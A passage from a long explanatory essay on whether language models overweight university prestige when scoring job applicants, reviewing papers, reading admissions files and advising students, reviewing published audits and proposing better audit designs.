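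He can test the masking by asking the model to guess past applicants' universities from their masked CVs. If it guesses well, the masking has failed to hide the name. Poor guesses are reassuring but not conclusive, because a clue may still affect the model's scores even when the model can't name the university. A more direct test is to change one clue at a time and see whether the score changes. If Anna's score falls when he replaces *The Tech* with the student newspaper of a little-known university and leaves the rest of her CV the same, the model is probably still raising her score because of MIT.

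## How language models weigh prestige, and what the audits establish

Researchers test language models for bias mainly with swap experiments. They write an application, change one detail in a copy, such as the university, and ask the model to judge both versions. Social scientists have long used the method to study human employers, as Gaddis did with his fictitious Harvard graduates. Models are easier to study because a model that starts each conversation afresh can judge the same CV fifty times with no memory of the other copies, whereas an employer would become suspicious.

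Many researchers use a *factorial design*, in which they vary several details and test every combination. If each applicant's name appears equally often with each university, the names can't explain why MIT applicants score higher on average.

Most audits report either a gap in average scores or a *flip rate*, the share of test cases in which the model's decision changes after the swap. The two can give very different impressions of the same effect. Suppose a model's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, and the name "MIT" adds 0.16 points. If an employer interviews the top half of applicants, the name changes the outcome for about 5% of them and raises an applicant's chance of an interview from 50% to 55%. If the employer interviews only the top 2.3%, the name changes the outcome for fewer than 1% of applicants but raises the chance of an interview by about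 a third, from 2.3% to 3.0%.

### Early results

Ranjan and Gupta (2024), in *Evaluation of LLMs Biases Towards Elite Universities*, asked GPT-3.5, Gemini and Claude 3 Sonnet to invent 432 people with jobs such as software engineer at Microsoft, Meta or Google. The models gave 72.45% of them degrees from elite universities, compared with 8.56% in LinkedIn data. This shows that the models associated such jobs with elite universities, but Ranjan and Gupta did not ask them to judge applicants from other universities.

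In *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*, Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025) asked twelve models, the newest of them GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, to score from 1 to 10 how well a CV matched a job. They took 400 pairs of real job descriptions and CVs from 40 occupations and made 80 versions of each pair by changing the applicant's name and college. The colleges included Ivy League, historically Black, women's and lesser-known colleges. The researchers called a model biased in an occupation if the name or college still helped explain its scores after a regression had dropped the details that mattered least.

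The college affected scores more often than the name did. Effects of race and gender had largely disappeared from the later Llama models, but the college still affected Llama 3.1's scores in 40% of occupations, up from 20% for the previous version. The OpenAI models did better, and GPT-4o showed almost no effect of college or name.

The 40% figure doesn't measure the size of the effects. On average, Llama 3.1 scored graduates of historically Black and women's colleges within 0.04 points of Ivy League graduates. It tended to score graduates of the historically Black colleges slightly higher, so scores didn't simply rise with prestige.

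### MIT against Framingham State

Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache published three experiments together in June 2026, using four small models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B.

In the first experiment, applicants from MIT scored 0.30 points higher than applicants from the University of Guayaquil in Ecuador, with universities in Chile and Colombia in between. But each university was in a different country, so the gap might reflect the country rather than the university's prestige.

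The second experiment separated the effect of prestige from the effect of being in the United States. It used a prestigious and a less prestigious university in the United States (MIT and Framingham State) and a similar pair elsewhere (the National Autonomous University of Mexico, or UNAM, and Guayaquil). In scenarios about hiring research scientists, prestige added 0.16 points and a US university added 0.19. The 95% confidence interval for prestige ran from 0.04 to 0.29, so the true effect could be negligible or nearly twice the estimate. For business loans, prestige added 0.28 points.

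Most of the prestige effect came from the comparison between MIT and Framingham State. Across all five kinds of decision, MIT had an advantage of 0.29 points over Framingham State, while UNAM had an advantage of only 0.08 over Guayaquil. This may be because MIT is unusually famous even among prestigious universities, or because the models have less information about how Latin American universities differ.

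UNAM and Framingham State scored almost the same, 7.53 and 7.47. Both prestige and country seem to affect the score, and here UNAM's greater prestige roughly offsets Framingham State's advantage of being in the United States.

The third experiment varied where the applicant had published. A paper in *Nature* added 1.94 points compared with one in a little-known journal that Leyva-Vázquez edits, while MIT added 0.34 compared with Guayaquil. MIT's advantage was 0.53 points among applicants with a paper in the little-known journal and 0.15 among those with a paper in *Nature*.

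This is what should happen if a paper in *Nature* is good evidence about a researcher, because the university's name then adds less. It is weak evidence that the models don't just add a fixed bonus. However, the researchers point out that applicants with *Nature* papers already scored close to 8, which may have left less room for MIT to raise their scores.

### Decisions that flip

In February 2026, Basu and Chakraborty (2026, *When Names Change Verdicts*) measured flip rates, or how often swapping a detail changed a model's decision, for 11 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. They wrote short cases in ten fields, with decisions such as whether to interview an applicant or approve a loan. A demographic swap might change "James Smith" to "Jamal Washington", an authority swap might replace a credential from MIT with one from a state university, and a framing swap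 might change "95% of patients survived" to "5% of patients died".

| Swap | Flip rate, all fields | Flip rate, hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic | 2.2% | 2.7% |
| Authority | 5.8% | 10.9% |
| Framing | 5.0% | 4.5% |

About 5% of decisions flipped when Basu and Chakraborty changed only punctuation or swapped one word for a synonym, edits that should not affect a decision. The average rate for authority does not stand out from that noise level, but the rate in hiring, 10.9%, is about twice as high. Each model judged only ten hiring cases of this kind, so that rate represents about 12 flips in 110 comparisons, with a confidence interval of 6.4% to 18.1%.

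Changing the applicant's name flipped only 2.2% of decisions, which is puzzling if random variation alone flips 5%. The supposedly harmless edits may have affected some decisions, or the models may have been less consistent on those cases. If the real noise is nearer 2%, the evidence that models respond to authority is stronger than it appears.

"Authority" also covers more than universities. The highest flip rate, 22.6%, was for investment advice, where one swap replaced JP Morgan's top analyst with a retail investor's blog. Trusting the analyst more is not obviously a mistake.

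Authority swaps flipped 2% of Claude Opus 4.6's decisions, 6% of GPT-5.2's and 10% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. But each figure is based on about 100 cases across all ten fields and includes flips both for and against the more prestigious candidate.

### Letting a rubric decide

Basu and Chakraborty also tested a remedy. The model extracts facts from the case and enters them in a fixed form, and an ordinary computer program then adds up points and makes the decision. In their loan example, good credit earns two points, stable employment and low debt earn one each, and the program approves anyone with at least two.

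The program does not receive the name of the university, so if Anna's and Beth's CVs produce the same entries for experience, skills and education, it has to treat them alike. The table gives flip rates across all three kinds of swap.

| Model | Model decides | Rubric decides |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.7% | 2.5% |
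| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.3% | 2.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 5.7% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.7% | 6.2% |

The remedy helped seven of the nine models and made GPT-5.2 worse, probably because it extracted the facts inconsistently. It worked best in hiring, where no decisions flipped. But in university admissions, the flip rate for authority swaps rose from 0.9% when the models made the decisions to 12.2% with the rubric.

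One likely weakness is that some entries on the form are themselves judgments. The hiring form includes fit with the role, and the admissions form includes fit with the programme. If a model rates Anna's fit as "strong" and Beth's as "moderate" because of their universities, prestige still affects the decision, and the rubric makes the decision look more objective than it is.

A rubric with no entry for the university also gives prestige no weight, which is a mistake if the university's name provides useful information that the other entries don't. The employer could award points for a famous university, but a fixed bonus would be too large for some applicants and too small for others. Anyone who could read the rubric would at least see how many points the name added and could dispute the number.

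### Job advertisements in China and freelancers in France

*Algorithmic Bias as a Situated Practice*, a conference abstract from August 2026, describes a much larger experiment. The researchers used 385,395 Chinese job advertisements and varied each candidate's gender, grades and university. Several models, which the abstract doesn't name, selected and ranked the candidates.

An elite degree helped women less than men. The coefficient for the difference is −0.066. If that is in log-odds, the usual unit in this kind of analysis, the degree multiplied women's odds of selection by a factor about 6% smaller than men's. High grades also helped women less, and the bias grew when the prompt simulated time pressure.

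This result is easier to interpret than an average preference for elite universities. People can disagree about how much an elite degree should count, but a screener that gives it more weight on a man's CV than on a woman's is treating women worse because of their sex. Employers usually can't defend that by pointing out that elite degrees predict performance.

*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (January 2026) reports how Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 10,800 invented freelancers against 16 invented projects, a total of 172,800 combinations. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, who work for the French freelance marketplace Malt, varied the freelancers' skills, experience, daily rates, customer ratings and many other attributes. They also varied the level of degree, bachelor's or master's, but not the university.

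Degree level made little difference on average. The model lowered scores most for freelancers with too little experience or no previous work on the platform. A weighted sum of the freelancers' details explained 90% of the variation in scores.

The same design would be useful for studying prestige because it shows how a model weighs one qualification against another. Suppose "MIT" added 0.16 points and each extra year of experience added 0.08. The name would then be worth two years of experience. An employer may not know whether 0.16 points is too much, but might well have an opinion about whether a famous university should count as much as two years of experience.

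### Peer review

*Prestige over merit*, the peer-review audit that compared Harvard with Bridgewater State and Stanford with Stanislaus, used ten papers from a leading scientific journal. GPT-4o-mini recognised who had written six of them, so the researchers altered titles and abstracts until it no longer did. They then attached 40 invented names and four universities to the papers and collected 402,500 responses between December 2024 and February 2025.

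A less prestigious university lowered quality scores by about 1% when the model acted as an editor and 0.6% when it acted as a specialist reviewer. The share of reviews that recommended rejection rose from 6.7% to 7.2%, but this result is fragile. The increase in recommended rejections was 1.6 percentage points larger for women than for men, a difference that held up after correction for multiple comparisons.

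The researchers had a different model, GPT-4.1-nano, write 8,000 CVs for the same invented academics to find out what it assumed about people at these universities. It gave those at Harvard and Stanford more publications and citations, and exaggerated real differences between institutions. It also gave them tenure, a permanent academic post, far more often, although tenure is actually more common at universities that do less research. The model understated how often women have tenure, giving it to 31.1% of women and 54.6% of men, while the national figures for full-time teaching staff are 40.8% and 53.7%.

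Some models mention the university in their responses. In examples from *Justice in Judgment* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite often raised an author's affiliation with a lower-ranked institution as a concern but never mentioned a higher-ranked one. QwQ-32B sometimes praised prestigious affiliations and criticised others. In a few cases it mentioned the weaker affiliation and then gave that version of the paper the higher score, as though overcompensating.

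A model can also have a preference that its scores don't show. *Prestige over merit* describes an audit of nine models in which some biases were barely visible in the ratings but reappeared in the probabilities the models assigned to each possible rating. For example, a model might rate both versions of a paper "7" but assign a higher probability to "8" for the version with a Harvard affiliation.

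Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found no effect of affiliation on review scores. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed 165 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Qwen's average score was 7.43 with no affiliation, 7.44 with a prestigious one and 7.38 with an obscure one. Pixtral's scores were just as close.

But these models hardly distinguished good papers from bad ones either. When given only the text, both models gave average scores of 7.0 to 7.2 to papers that people had clearly rejected and to those they had clearly accepted, while people's averages were 3.4 and 6.8. The models also missed 88% of the errors that Alharbi had planted. Models this insensitive to a paper's content may also be insensitive to the author's university, so the result doesn't show that a more discerning model would ignore it. The obscure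 universities were also fictitious, which is a different test from using a real university with a modest reputation.

Prestige can also affect what a model writes for someone it isn't judging. *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) found that models gave more complex explanations to students from the Ivy League or the Indian Institutes of Technology than to students from community colleges or Indian state colleges. The differences ranged from 0.17 to 0.38 standard deviations. A student at a community college may have wanted the more complex explanation, though it isn't necessarily better.

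### How old the evidence is

A recently published audit may have tested older models. The August 2026 version of *Prestige over merit* uses a model from July 2024. The newest models in these tests of prestige are the ones Basu and Chakraborty examined in February 2026, and the strongest models of late 2026 are considerably more capable than these.

The latest hiring audits mostly concern applicants' names. Roy, Majumdar and Deb reported in *Can AI Judge You?* (November 2026) that four models, tested on 210 CVs for 14 jobs, showed little or no bias linked to race, ethnicity or Indian caste surnames. They did not vary the university on the CVs, so a vendor couldn't use a similar result to show that its software treats Beth fairly.

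Newer models may be better or worse than older ones. In Iso's audit, the effect of the college had been declining, but it became more common between two versions of Llama. The only way to know how a current model treats Framingham State graduates is to test that model.

### When a changed score is not bias

A current model that scores Anna higher than Beth may not be responding to prestige. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, wrote CVs for 102 invented candidates and changed only the wording or layout. In small open models, these changes altered between 28.5% and 45.6% of comparisons between two candidates. The models were very unstable, even allowing for the fifth of pairs in which the candidates were meant to be equally good and a tiny change in either score could create a winner.

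This kind of noise tends to cancel out when researchers average many scores, because random changes are as likely to help MIT as to hurt it, but it raises the flip rate, because flips in either direction count. A flip rate is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers also report how often harmless changes flip decisions.

How a model is asked to judge applicants also affects its decisions. Roy and colleagues found that models generally distinguished qualifications better when they scored applicants than when they passed or failed them. When models compared two CVs, the order of the CVs affected which one they chose. A prestige effect could likewise appear in one format and not in another.

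Some preferences appear only when a model has to choose between people. AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026), in *Need or Reputation?*, had models play a professor who receives emails asking for articles, data or a CV. At first, every model agreed to every request, wherever it came from. When the models had to choose between two people, the large models favoured people from poorer countries. The small ones favoured people from the Global North, a group of mostly rich countries, even when the other person's country was just as rich.

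A preference like this might only break ties. Even so, it could keep Beth from getting an interview, because employers often have more good applicants than places.

### Why using prestige is not the same as overusing it

Even a real and consistent effect of prestige doesn't prove that a model is biased, unless we already know that prestige is irrelevant. Most audits start from the assumption that it is. Basu and Chakraborty classify the source of a credential as irrelevant before running any tests, and Iso's group defines an unbiased model as one in which the college has no effect.

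Researchers may find the assumption natural because they wrote both CVs and know that everything else is the same. But the model has only two similar CVs, which leave out too much to show that Anna and Beth are equally capable. In the earlier example, an employer with correct averages and a rough test should rate Anna 0.25 higher than Beth when their test scores are equal. An auditor who saw that gap would call him biased, even though he gave prestige exactly the weight it warranted.

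*Prestige over merit* replies that a reviewer can read the whole paper, so the author's university adds no information about it. This argument is stronger for papers than for CVs, since a CV only summarizes a person. But a reviewer usually can't check from the paper whether the laboratory recorded its measurements carefully, and a university's reputation might be weak evidence about that. The researchers also suggest that affiliation may be a better guide to research capacity in biology, where work depends on expensive laboratories.

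Even if affiliation predicted which papers contained errors, a journal might still want reviewers to ignore it, out of fairness or because peer review is meant to judge the paper and not its author.

The swap experiments show that several models use prestige when the input reveals it. That is enough to refute a vendor's claim that universities have no effect on its model's output. The generated CVs come closer to showing a mistake, because they can be compared with national statistics, and the model got the pattern of tenure backwards. But we don't know whether this error caused the lower review scores, particularly because the CVs and the reviews came from different models.

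### Criterion and discriminant validity

Castleman and colleagues separate two abilities that a good screener needs. *Criterion validity* is the ability to respond to relevant differences between candidates. *Discriminant validity* is the ability to ignore irrelevant ones. They measure each as a proportion:

Criterion validity = unequal pairs in which the screener picks the better candidate / all unequal pairs

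Discriminant validity = equal pairs in which the screener declines to choose / all equal pairs

To create unequal pairs, the researchers wrote a CV that met a job's requirements exactly, then removed some required qualifications or added some preferred ones. To create equal pairs, they reworded a CV and added details that suggested a different race or gender. The jobs came from 186 real advertisements.

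Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better candidate in 96% of unequal pairs. Many models did worse, especially when the two CVs were similar. Models also often picked a winner between equal candidates when they should have declined to choose.

Measuring both abilities prevents some misleading results. A model that gives every applicant 7.1 has perfect discriminant validity but no criterion validity. Alharbi's reviewers came close to this, so an audit that only swapped affiliations would have made them look fair.

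But we can't use the measures to determine whether Anna should be ahead, because someone has to decide before the test begins whether "MIT" is relevant. Picking Anna counts in favour of a model's criterion validity if "MIT" is relevant and against its discriminant validity if it isn't.

Calling prestige relevant doesn't settle how much it should count either. A model that put Anna 3 points ahead would get the same mark as one that put her 0.03 ahead. The scheme also has no correct answer when each candidate has a qualification the other lacks, as would happen if Beth had an extra year of experience. Too much weight on prestige does the most harm in such cases, because it can put the worse candidate first.

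### An audit that could measure excess weight

To measure excess weight, an auditor needs to know how much the university's name changes a model's estimate and how much it should. Both have to be in the same units. The auditor should therefore ask the model to predict something measurable, such as an applicant's mark on a sample data-analysis task, instead of asking for a score out of 10.

By swapping the university's name, an auditor can measure how much the name changes the model's prediction. To find out how much it should change the prediction, the auditor needs real applicants' results. Suppose a firm gives every applicant the task, and the people who mark it don't know where anyone studied. If MIT graduates do worse than the model predicted, while Framingham State graduates do as well as predicted, the model has overrated the MIT graduates.

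That might be because the model gives too much weight to something other than the name that is common on MIT graduates' CVs, such as internships at famous banks. If swapping the name barely changes the predictions, the problem is probably the internships.

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) explains that people can build bias into an algorithm through the information they give it, the outcome they train it to predict and the training procedure. An audit can also mislead if it judges a model against the wrong outcome. Sood's RecruitBench, a student project at Stanford, tests screening models against how far real candidates got in the hiring process. That is better than testing them against another model's opinion, but if the interviewers favoured MIT, the test would reward models that do the same. Using only the people a firm hired would cause a different problem, since the Framingham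 State graduates among them may be unusually strong.

The auditor should also vary how much the model knows about each applicant. The table uses the earlier example, in which graduates of the two universities differ by 0.5 on average. For Anna and Beth, who have the same test score, it compares the lead Anna should have with the lead two imaginary models give her.

| Evidence besides the university | Warranted lead | Model P | Model Q | Model Q's excess |
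|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Rough test | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Good test | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

Model P adjusts its bonus for MIT graduates to the other evidence about them, while Model Q gives them all the same bonus. An auditor who tried only the rough test would find no difference between the models. Model Q gives prestige too little weight when there is no test and too much when there is a good one. The experiment with *Nature* comes closest to varying the evidence in this way, but it used invented applicants, so nobody can say how large the gaps should have been.

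A firm using the good test would need about 140 applicants from each university to have an 80% chance of detecting Model Q's excess of 0.15, assuming it could measure ability perfectly afterwards. If the later measurement were as noisy as the rough test, the firm would need about 840 from each. Few employers get that many applications from Framingham State, so most would have to group similar universities or share data.

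The audit method also needs testing. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026) notes that researchers rarely confirm that their method can detect bias at all. An auditor could check this by telling a model to favour MIT and seeing whether the audit detects the bias. Swapping one little-known university for another would show how much scores change when prestige stays about the same. *Beyond the Name* (2026), a study of cues to ethnicity on Australian CVs, used two independently written passages for each cue, which makes it less likely that one odd phrase explains the result. An auditor of prestige could use several pairs of universities for the same reason.

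Finally, the auditor should give the same applications to human recruiters. *Prestige over merit* had no human reviewers and acknowledges that it therefore can't show whether the model is more or less biased than people are. Suppose recruiters gave MIT an excess of 0.30 and the model gave it 0.15. Both would be unfair to Beth, but she would do better with the model.

Hoffmann and colleagues suggest showing recruiters the same invented profiles that they gave to Gemini. *Human and LLM-Based Resume Matching*, by Vaishampayan, Leary and colleagues, compared GPT-4's ratings of 736 real CVs with people's ratings. Such comparisons show where models and people disagree, but the auditor still needs the marks from the task to tell who is right. If a recruiter overrated MIT, for example, a model that judged it correctly would look biased against its graduates.

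## Why admissions and advice differ from hiring

An auditor can judge a hiring model by how well applicants later do the work, because that is most of what an employer wants from them. A university also wants students who will do well on its courses, but it exists largely for its students' benefit, and many universities take public money to serve people who don't already have the best prospects. A place at an elite college can raise someone's chance of a top income or a prestigious job. If the college ranks applicants only by predicted success, it will often give that advantage to people who already have several others.

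Jobs bring advantages too, so the difference is one of degree. But whether a school's name is relevant depends on the purpose of the decision, and a model told only to "score this applicant" has to infer that purpose.

### One school name, two readings

An admissions reader who knows an applicant's high school can judge how demanding her courses were and how many advanced ones she could have taken. Two advanced courses are a light load at a school that offers twenty, but at a school that offers two, she has taken everything available. The reader can also give extra credit for an A in an unusually hard course.

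These readings can lead to opposite conclusions even when two applicants have the same test score. Ella goes to a rich school and Femi to a poor one. Pupils at the two schools are equally able on average, but better teaching and coaching raise scores at Ella's school by 0.5. Ella and Femi both score 1 on an entrance test as noisy as the rough test Anna and Beth took.

If Ella's head start is real learning that will help her just as much at university, her expected performance is 0.75 and Femi's is 0.5, by the same arithmetic as for Anna and Beth. If it is only coaching in exam technique, the university should subtract 0.5 from her score before estimating her ability. Her estimate is then 0.25, and Femi's is still 0.5.

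| Share of the head start that lasts | Ella's expected performance | Femi's expected performance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Half | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 |

When less than half of the head start lasts, accurate prediction and the wish to make up for unequal schooling both favour Femi. When more than half lasts, the two aims conflict. How much lasts may depend on which outcome the university predicts. Good maths teaching at school probably helps more with first-year physics than with final-year results in philosophy.

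The university could instead ask who would gain more from the place. Suppose career prospects are scored from 0 to 100. Ella would reach 80 with the place and 76 without it, because she has another good offer. Femi would reach 72 with it and 60 without it. Ella has the better prospects, but Femi would gain three times as much from the place.

Real applicants may not follow this pattern. Chetty and colleagues found that rich and poor students benefited about equally from elite American colleges, so a college can't assume that poorer applicants will gain more. It might still prefer Femi because she starts from a worse position, but that is a judgment about fairness, which better predictions wouldn't settle. The college also has to consider whether she would get enough support to pass.

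### Comparing pupils with their classmates

A class-rank plan admits pupils who are near the top of their own high school. Texas has used one since 1997, when it began guaranteeing places at its public universities to the top 10% of each class. The University of Texas at Austin now sets a stricter cutoff because so many applicants qualify.

Texas ranks pupils by grades, but this example uses test scores because they make the effect easier to see. Suppose one pupil at Ella's school and one at Femi's both score 2 on the entrance test. That score puts the pupil at Ella's school in the top 14% of her class and the pupil at Femi's in the top 8%, so only the pupil at Femi's school would make a 10% cutoff.

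In effect, the plan deducts the whole difference between the schools' averages. That gives the most accurate ranking if the schools' pupils are equally able and none of the head start lasts. If Ella's school selects pupils by exam, some of the difference reflects ability, and the plan penalises her for having strong classmates. Pupils may also avoid hard courses to protect their rank. But nobody has to judge how good a high school is, so neither an admissions officer nor a model can favour a famous one.

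### The end of Landscape

Other universities read each application alongside data about the applicant's school. Many American ones used Landscape, a free tool from the College Board, which runs the SAT. According to *Landscape*, a College Board description from when it was still running, the tool gave admissions officers consistent information about each applicant's high school and neighbourhood.

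The College Board ended Landscape in September 2025. *An Update on Landscape* cited changing federal and state policy on the use of demographic and geographic information, although the College Board had built the tool without data on race. Julie Park, a professor of education, argued that the decision would hold back efforts to admit more students from low-income families, according to the University of Maryland College of Education's *Op-Ed*.

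Landscape may have done less for such students than its supporters hoped. Black Enterprise describes a 2022 Brookings study in which disadvantaged applicants became more likely to get an offer after universities adopted the tool, but no more likely to enrol. Some may not have been able to afford to go, like Beth in one version of her story.

Universities that use context data also face more legal risk than they did before the 2023 Supreme Court ruling on race in admissions. The Justice Department has since argued that some criteria that don't mention race worked as proxies for it, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Harmeet Dhillon, the department's former civil-rights chief, said she had opened more than 100 investigations into universities and that staff were exploring whether AI could help analyse the admissions data (*Former DOJ Civil Rights Chief Says Division Exploring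 AI Use*, The Harvard Crimson, 2026).

Universities can still get SAT results from the College Board, and high schools usually send a profile of their courses and grading with each transcript. A model needs this information at least as much as a person does, because with only the school's name it has to rely on its training text, which probably contains a lot about famous private schools and very little about small rural ones.

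### Universities that use AI to read applications

Bloomberg Government's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (2026) reports that admissions departments across the United States are starting to use AI to read essays and review transcripts. Virginia Tech (2025) announced that a language model would replace one of the two people who used to score each applicant's essays. A second person reads the essays if the human and AI scores differ by more than two points on a 12-point scale. Previously, the two human scores had to differ by more than four points before another person read them. Staff still make all the admissions decisions.

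Gecker (2025) reports in *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it* that the university trained the model on its scoring rubric and past applicants' essays. The model can scan about 250,000 essays in under an hour, whereas a person takes about two minutes per essay.

The two-point rule should catch large errors, but it could miss a preference for certain schools. If readers have tended to reward the polished style that coached pupils learn, the model may have learned to reward it too, and the human reader won't disagree. Even if the human reader doesn't share the preference, a bonus of one or two points wouldn't trigger a second look. The university could check by comparing AI and human scores for each type of high school, and by having some essays marked by people who know how much coaching applicants received.

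At Caltech, an AI chatbot interviews applicants on video about research projects they have uploaded, and faculty members review the recordings. The tool helped screen roughly 10% of a recent group of applicants, according to a *Los Angeles Times* article carried by Magzter. The interviews may expose pupils who paid a consultant to do their project, but they can't show how many other pupils would have done equally good research if their school had known a scientist willing to supervise them.

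Other universities are using AI to find out more about applicants' circumstances. Stony Brook, in New York, is testing AI summaries that point out hardships mentioned in essays and recommendation letters, such as an illness, a parent's death or caring for siblings. Georgia Tech is testing a tool to find low-income students who qualify for federal grants but may not know it. Summaries can still mislead if they mention one applicant's difficulties and leave out another's. Stony Brook could check whether the high school's name causes this by changing only the name and comparing the summaries.

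Applicants don't always welcome AI tools in admissions. The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill drew heavy criticism after its student newspaper reported that AI was assessing the grammar and style of application essays. The university replied that trained people evaluate every application.

Nobody knows how widely colleges use AI in admissions. In September 2026, the chairman of the House Committee on Education and Workforce asked the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to find out, and to examine how colleges check that the AI treats applicants impartially. He cited reports that some colleges use AI to make final decisions or are considering it.

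### Graduate admissions

Graduate admissions are closer to hiring. Professors want doctoral students who will soon be able to do research, and universities often pay those students. If Anna and Beth both apply for a PhD in economics, the professors have good reason to ask whether Beth's courses covered enough maths. But they can check the syllabus or set a test, so they don't need to infer the answer from the name "Framingham State".

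Research experience is harder to compare. Anna may have worked for a professor who publishes in leading journals, while Beth's university offered few such jobs. Anna's experience should count heavily if students are expected to start research immediately. If they get two years of training first, what each applicant did with the opportunities she had should matter more.

Language models may not adjust for this difference. In Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache's scenarios about graduate scholarships, prestige added 0.16 points, the same as in hiring. The 95% confidence interval for scholarships ran from −0.02 to 0.34, so the true effect could be zero. Six scenarios for each kind of decision may also be too few to detect a real difference between scholarships and hiring.

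Models sometimes treat status differently depending on the task. AlDahoul and colleagues had models choose between requests from tenured professors and requests from people of other academic ranks. The odds of choosing the professor were about 90% lower when the request was for an unpublished dataset than when it was for a CV. The order of the requests also had a large effect, so the models' choices didn't depend only on who had the best reason to ask.

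### Describing employers without endorsing them

A model that scores Beth's application does so for the employer, but one that answers her career questions should serve her interests. She needs to know how employers behave, including when they behave badly.

A model can tell Beth that some consultancies interview few graduates of universities like hers, and still ignore her university's name when it screens applicants for someone else. Telling her this only describes what those consultancies do. Telling her that she would make a worse consultant than an MIT graduate would be a judgment about her, and saying that the consultancies are right to look elsewhere would endorse what they do.

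An accurate description can help her plan. At the response rates for white candidates in Gaddis's experiment, a graduate of a less selective university would need to send about 16 applications to get as many responses as an elite graduate gets from 10. The model should add that the experiment is more than ten years old, and that Mihut found no effect of prestige on callbacks for IT and accounting jobs.

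Advice can also be unfair because of what it leaves out. An estate agent who shows Black buyers only houses in Black neighbourhoods treats them unfairly, even if the agent describes every house truthfully. A model that never mentions MIT to a strong student because her family is poor would be doing something similar.

### Tests of university recommendations

In Ranjan and Gupta's 2024 experiment, models invented technology workers; they did not advise students. Top-ranked institutions made up 72.45% of the universities the models chose for these workers, compared with 8.56% in LinkedIn data. The experiment is sometimes cited as evidence that models steer people towards elite universities. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache, for example, describe the 72.45% as the models' suggestions and the 8.56% as real enrolment.

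The 72.45% is the number of times Stanford, MIT, Berkeley or Harvard appeared, divided by the number of invented workers. It isn't a share of people, because a worker with two degrees from these universities could count twice, which is how GPT-3.5 reached 116.67%.

The comparison also exaggerates the gap, because the invented workers were split equally between junior, middle and senior jobs, while the LinkedIn figure mostly reflects junior staff. The LinkedIn rates were 6.96% for junior, 16.58% for middle and 22.87% for senior jobs. Weighting the levels equally gives an average of about 15.5%, which means the models overstated these universities' presence nearly fivefold rather than more than eightfold. The error is still large, and a student who believed the models might wrongly conclude that Google rarely hires from other universities.

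In *Where Should I Study?*, Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025) asked three small open models to recommend three master's programmes to each of 360 invented students, who differed in gender, nationality and economic class. They asked for programmes where the student had a good chance of acceptance. Between 52% and 80% of the recommendations were for universities in the United States or Britain, and the models almost never recommended Indian universities.

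The researchers also scored each recommended university's reputation from 0 to 1 according to its place in a world ranking.

| Model | "High-class" students | "Low-class" students | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.65 | 0.55 | −16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.90 | 0.79 | −12% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.96 | 0.57 | −41% |

Shailya and colleagues call this "digital gatekeeping". The basic prompt didn't include the students' grades, so the models had no evidence that the poorer students were weaker. The models may have been favoring cheaper universities, which would be reasonable if they had checked the prices and mentioned scholarships. Or they may have treated poor students as less likely to get in. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

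Asking for universities that were "regionally accessible" didn't work well either. All three models recommended much less prestigious universities, but Mistral's were no more accessible than before by the researchers' measure. That measure is crude because it uses the distance between capital cities, adjusted for economic class, and leaves out tuition fees and visas.

The researchers warn that larger models may behave differently, and these three are far weaker than the chatbots students use in late 2026. A better test would present current models with students who have identical grades, budgets and goals and differ only in family background. It would also check whether the model asks about money before ruling anything out. The results could affect many people, as *How AI is influencing students' university decisions* (Seith, 2026) describes research in which AI had influenced the university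 decisions of nearly a quarter of students at international schools.

### What a truthful answer includes

Imagine Beth at 18, with offers from MIT and Framingham State. She asks a chatbot whether MIT is worth an extra $30,000 a year.

She first needs to know whether that is the real difference in price. Rich American universities often give large grants to students from poorer families, so the famous university may cost less than it seems, and sometimes less than the ordinary one. If a model's advice is based on the assumption that Beth can't afford MIT, she could miss out on a place she could have taken.

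If the difference is real and she borrows the full $120,000 at 6% interest, she will repay about $1,330 a month for ten years, or $16,000 a year. The model should compare this with the likely benefits to her of attending MIT. Elite colleges seem mainly to improve students' chances of reaching the very top, which might matter a lot if she wants to work at a leading consultancy and very little if she wants to be a schoolteacher. The model should also explain that the evidence is an imperfect guide to her choice, because most of it compares elite colleges with other selective ones.

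Besides earnings, the model should mention how many students finish each degree, what happens if she drops out with debt, and whether either university is better for her subject. The U.S. Department of Education told university leaders in August 2026 that dropout and loan-default rates were too high, and asked how they would make prices clearer.

Estimates of admission chances can easily seem more precise than they are. Virginia Tech received 57,622 applications for a class of 7,000, but the average chance of an offer was higher than 12%. Universities make more offers than they have places, because many people go elsewhere. The model also can't treat applications to different colleges as independent. If Beth had a 10% chance at each of five colleges and the decisions were independent, she would have a 41% chance of at least one offer. But selective colleges tend to favor the same applicants,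 so her real chance is probably lower.

An honest estimate of an applicant's chances may also have to reflect an unfair preference. If a college favours the children of alumni, the model should tell an applicant without that connection that her chances are below the published average, though this doesn't mean she deserves a place less.

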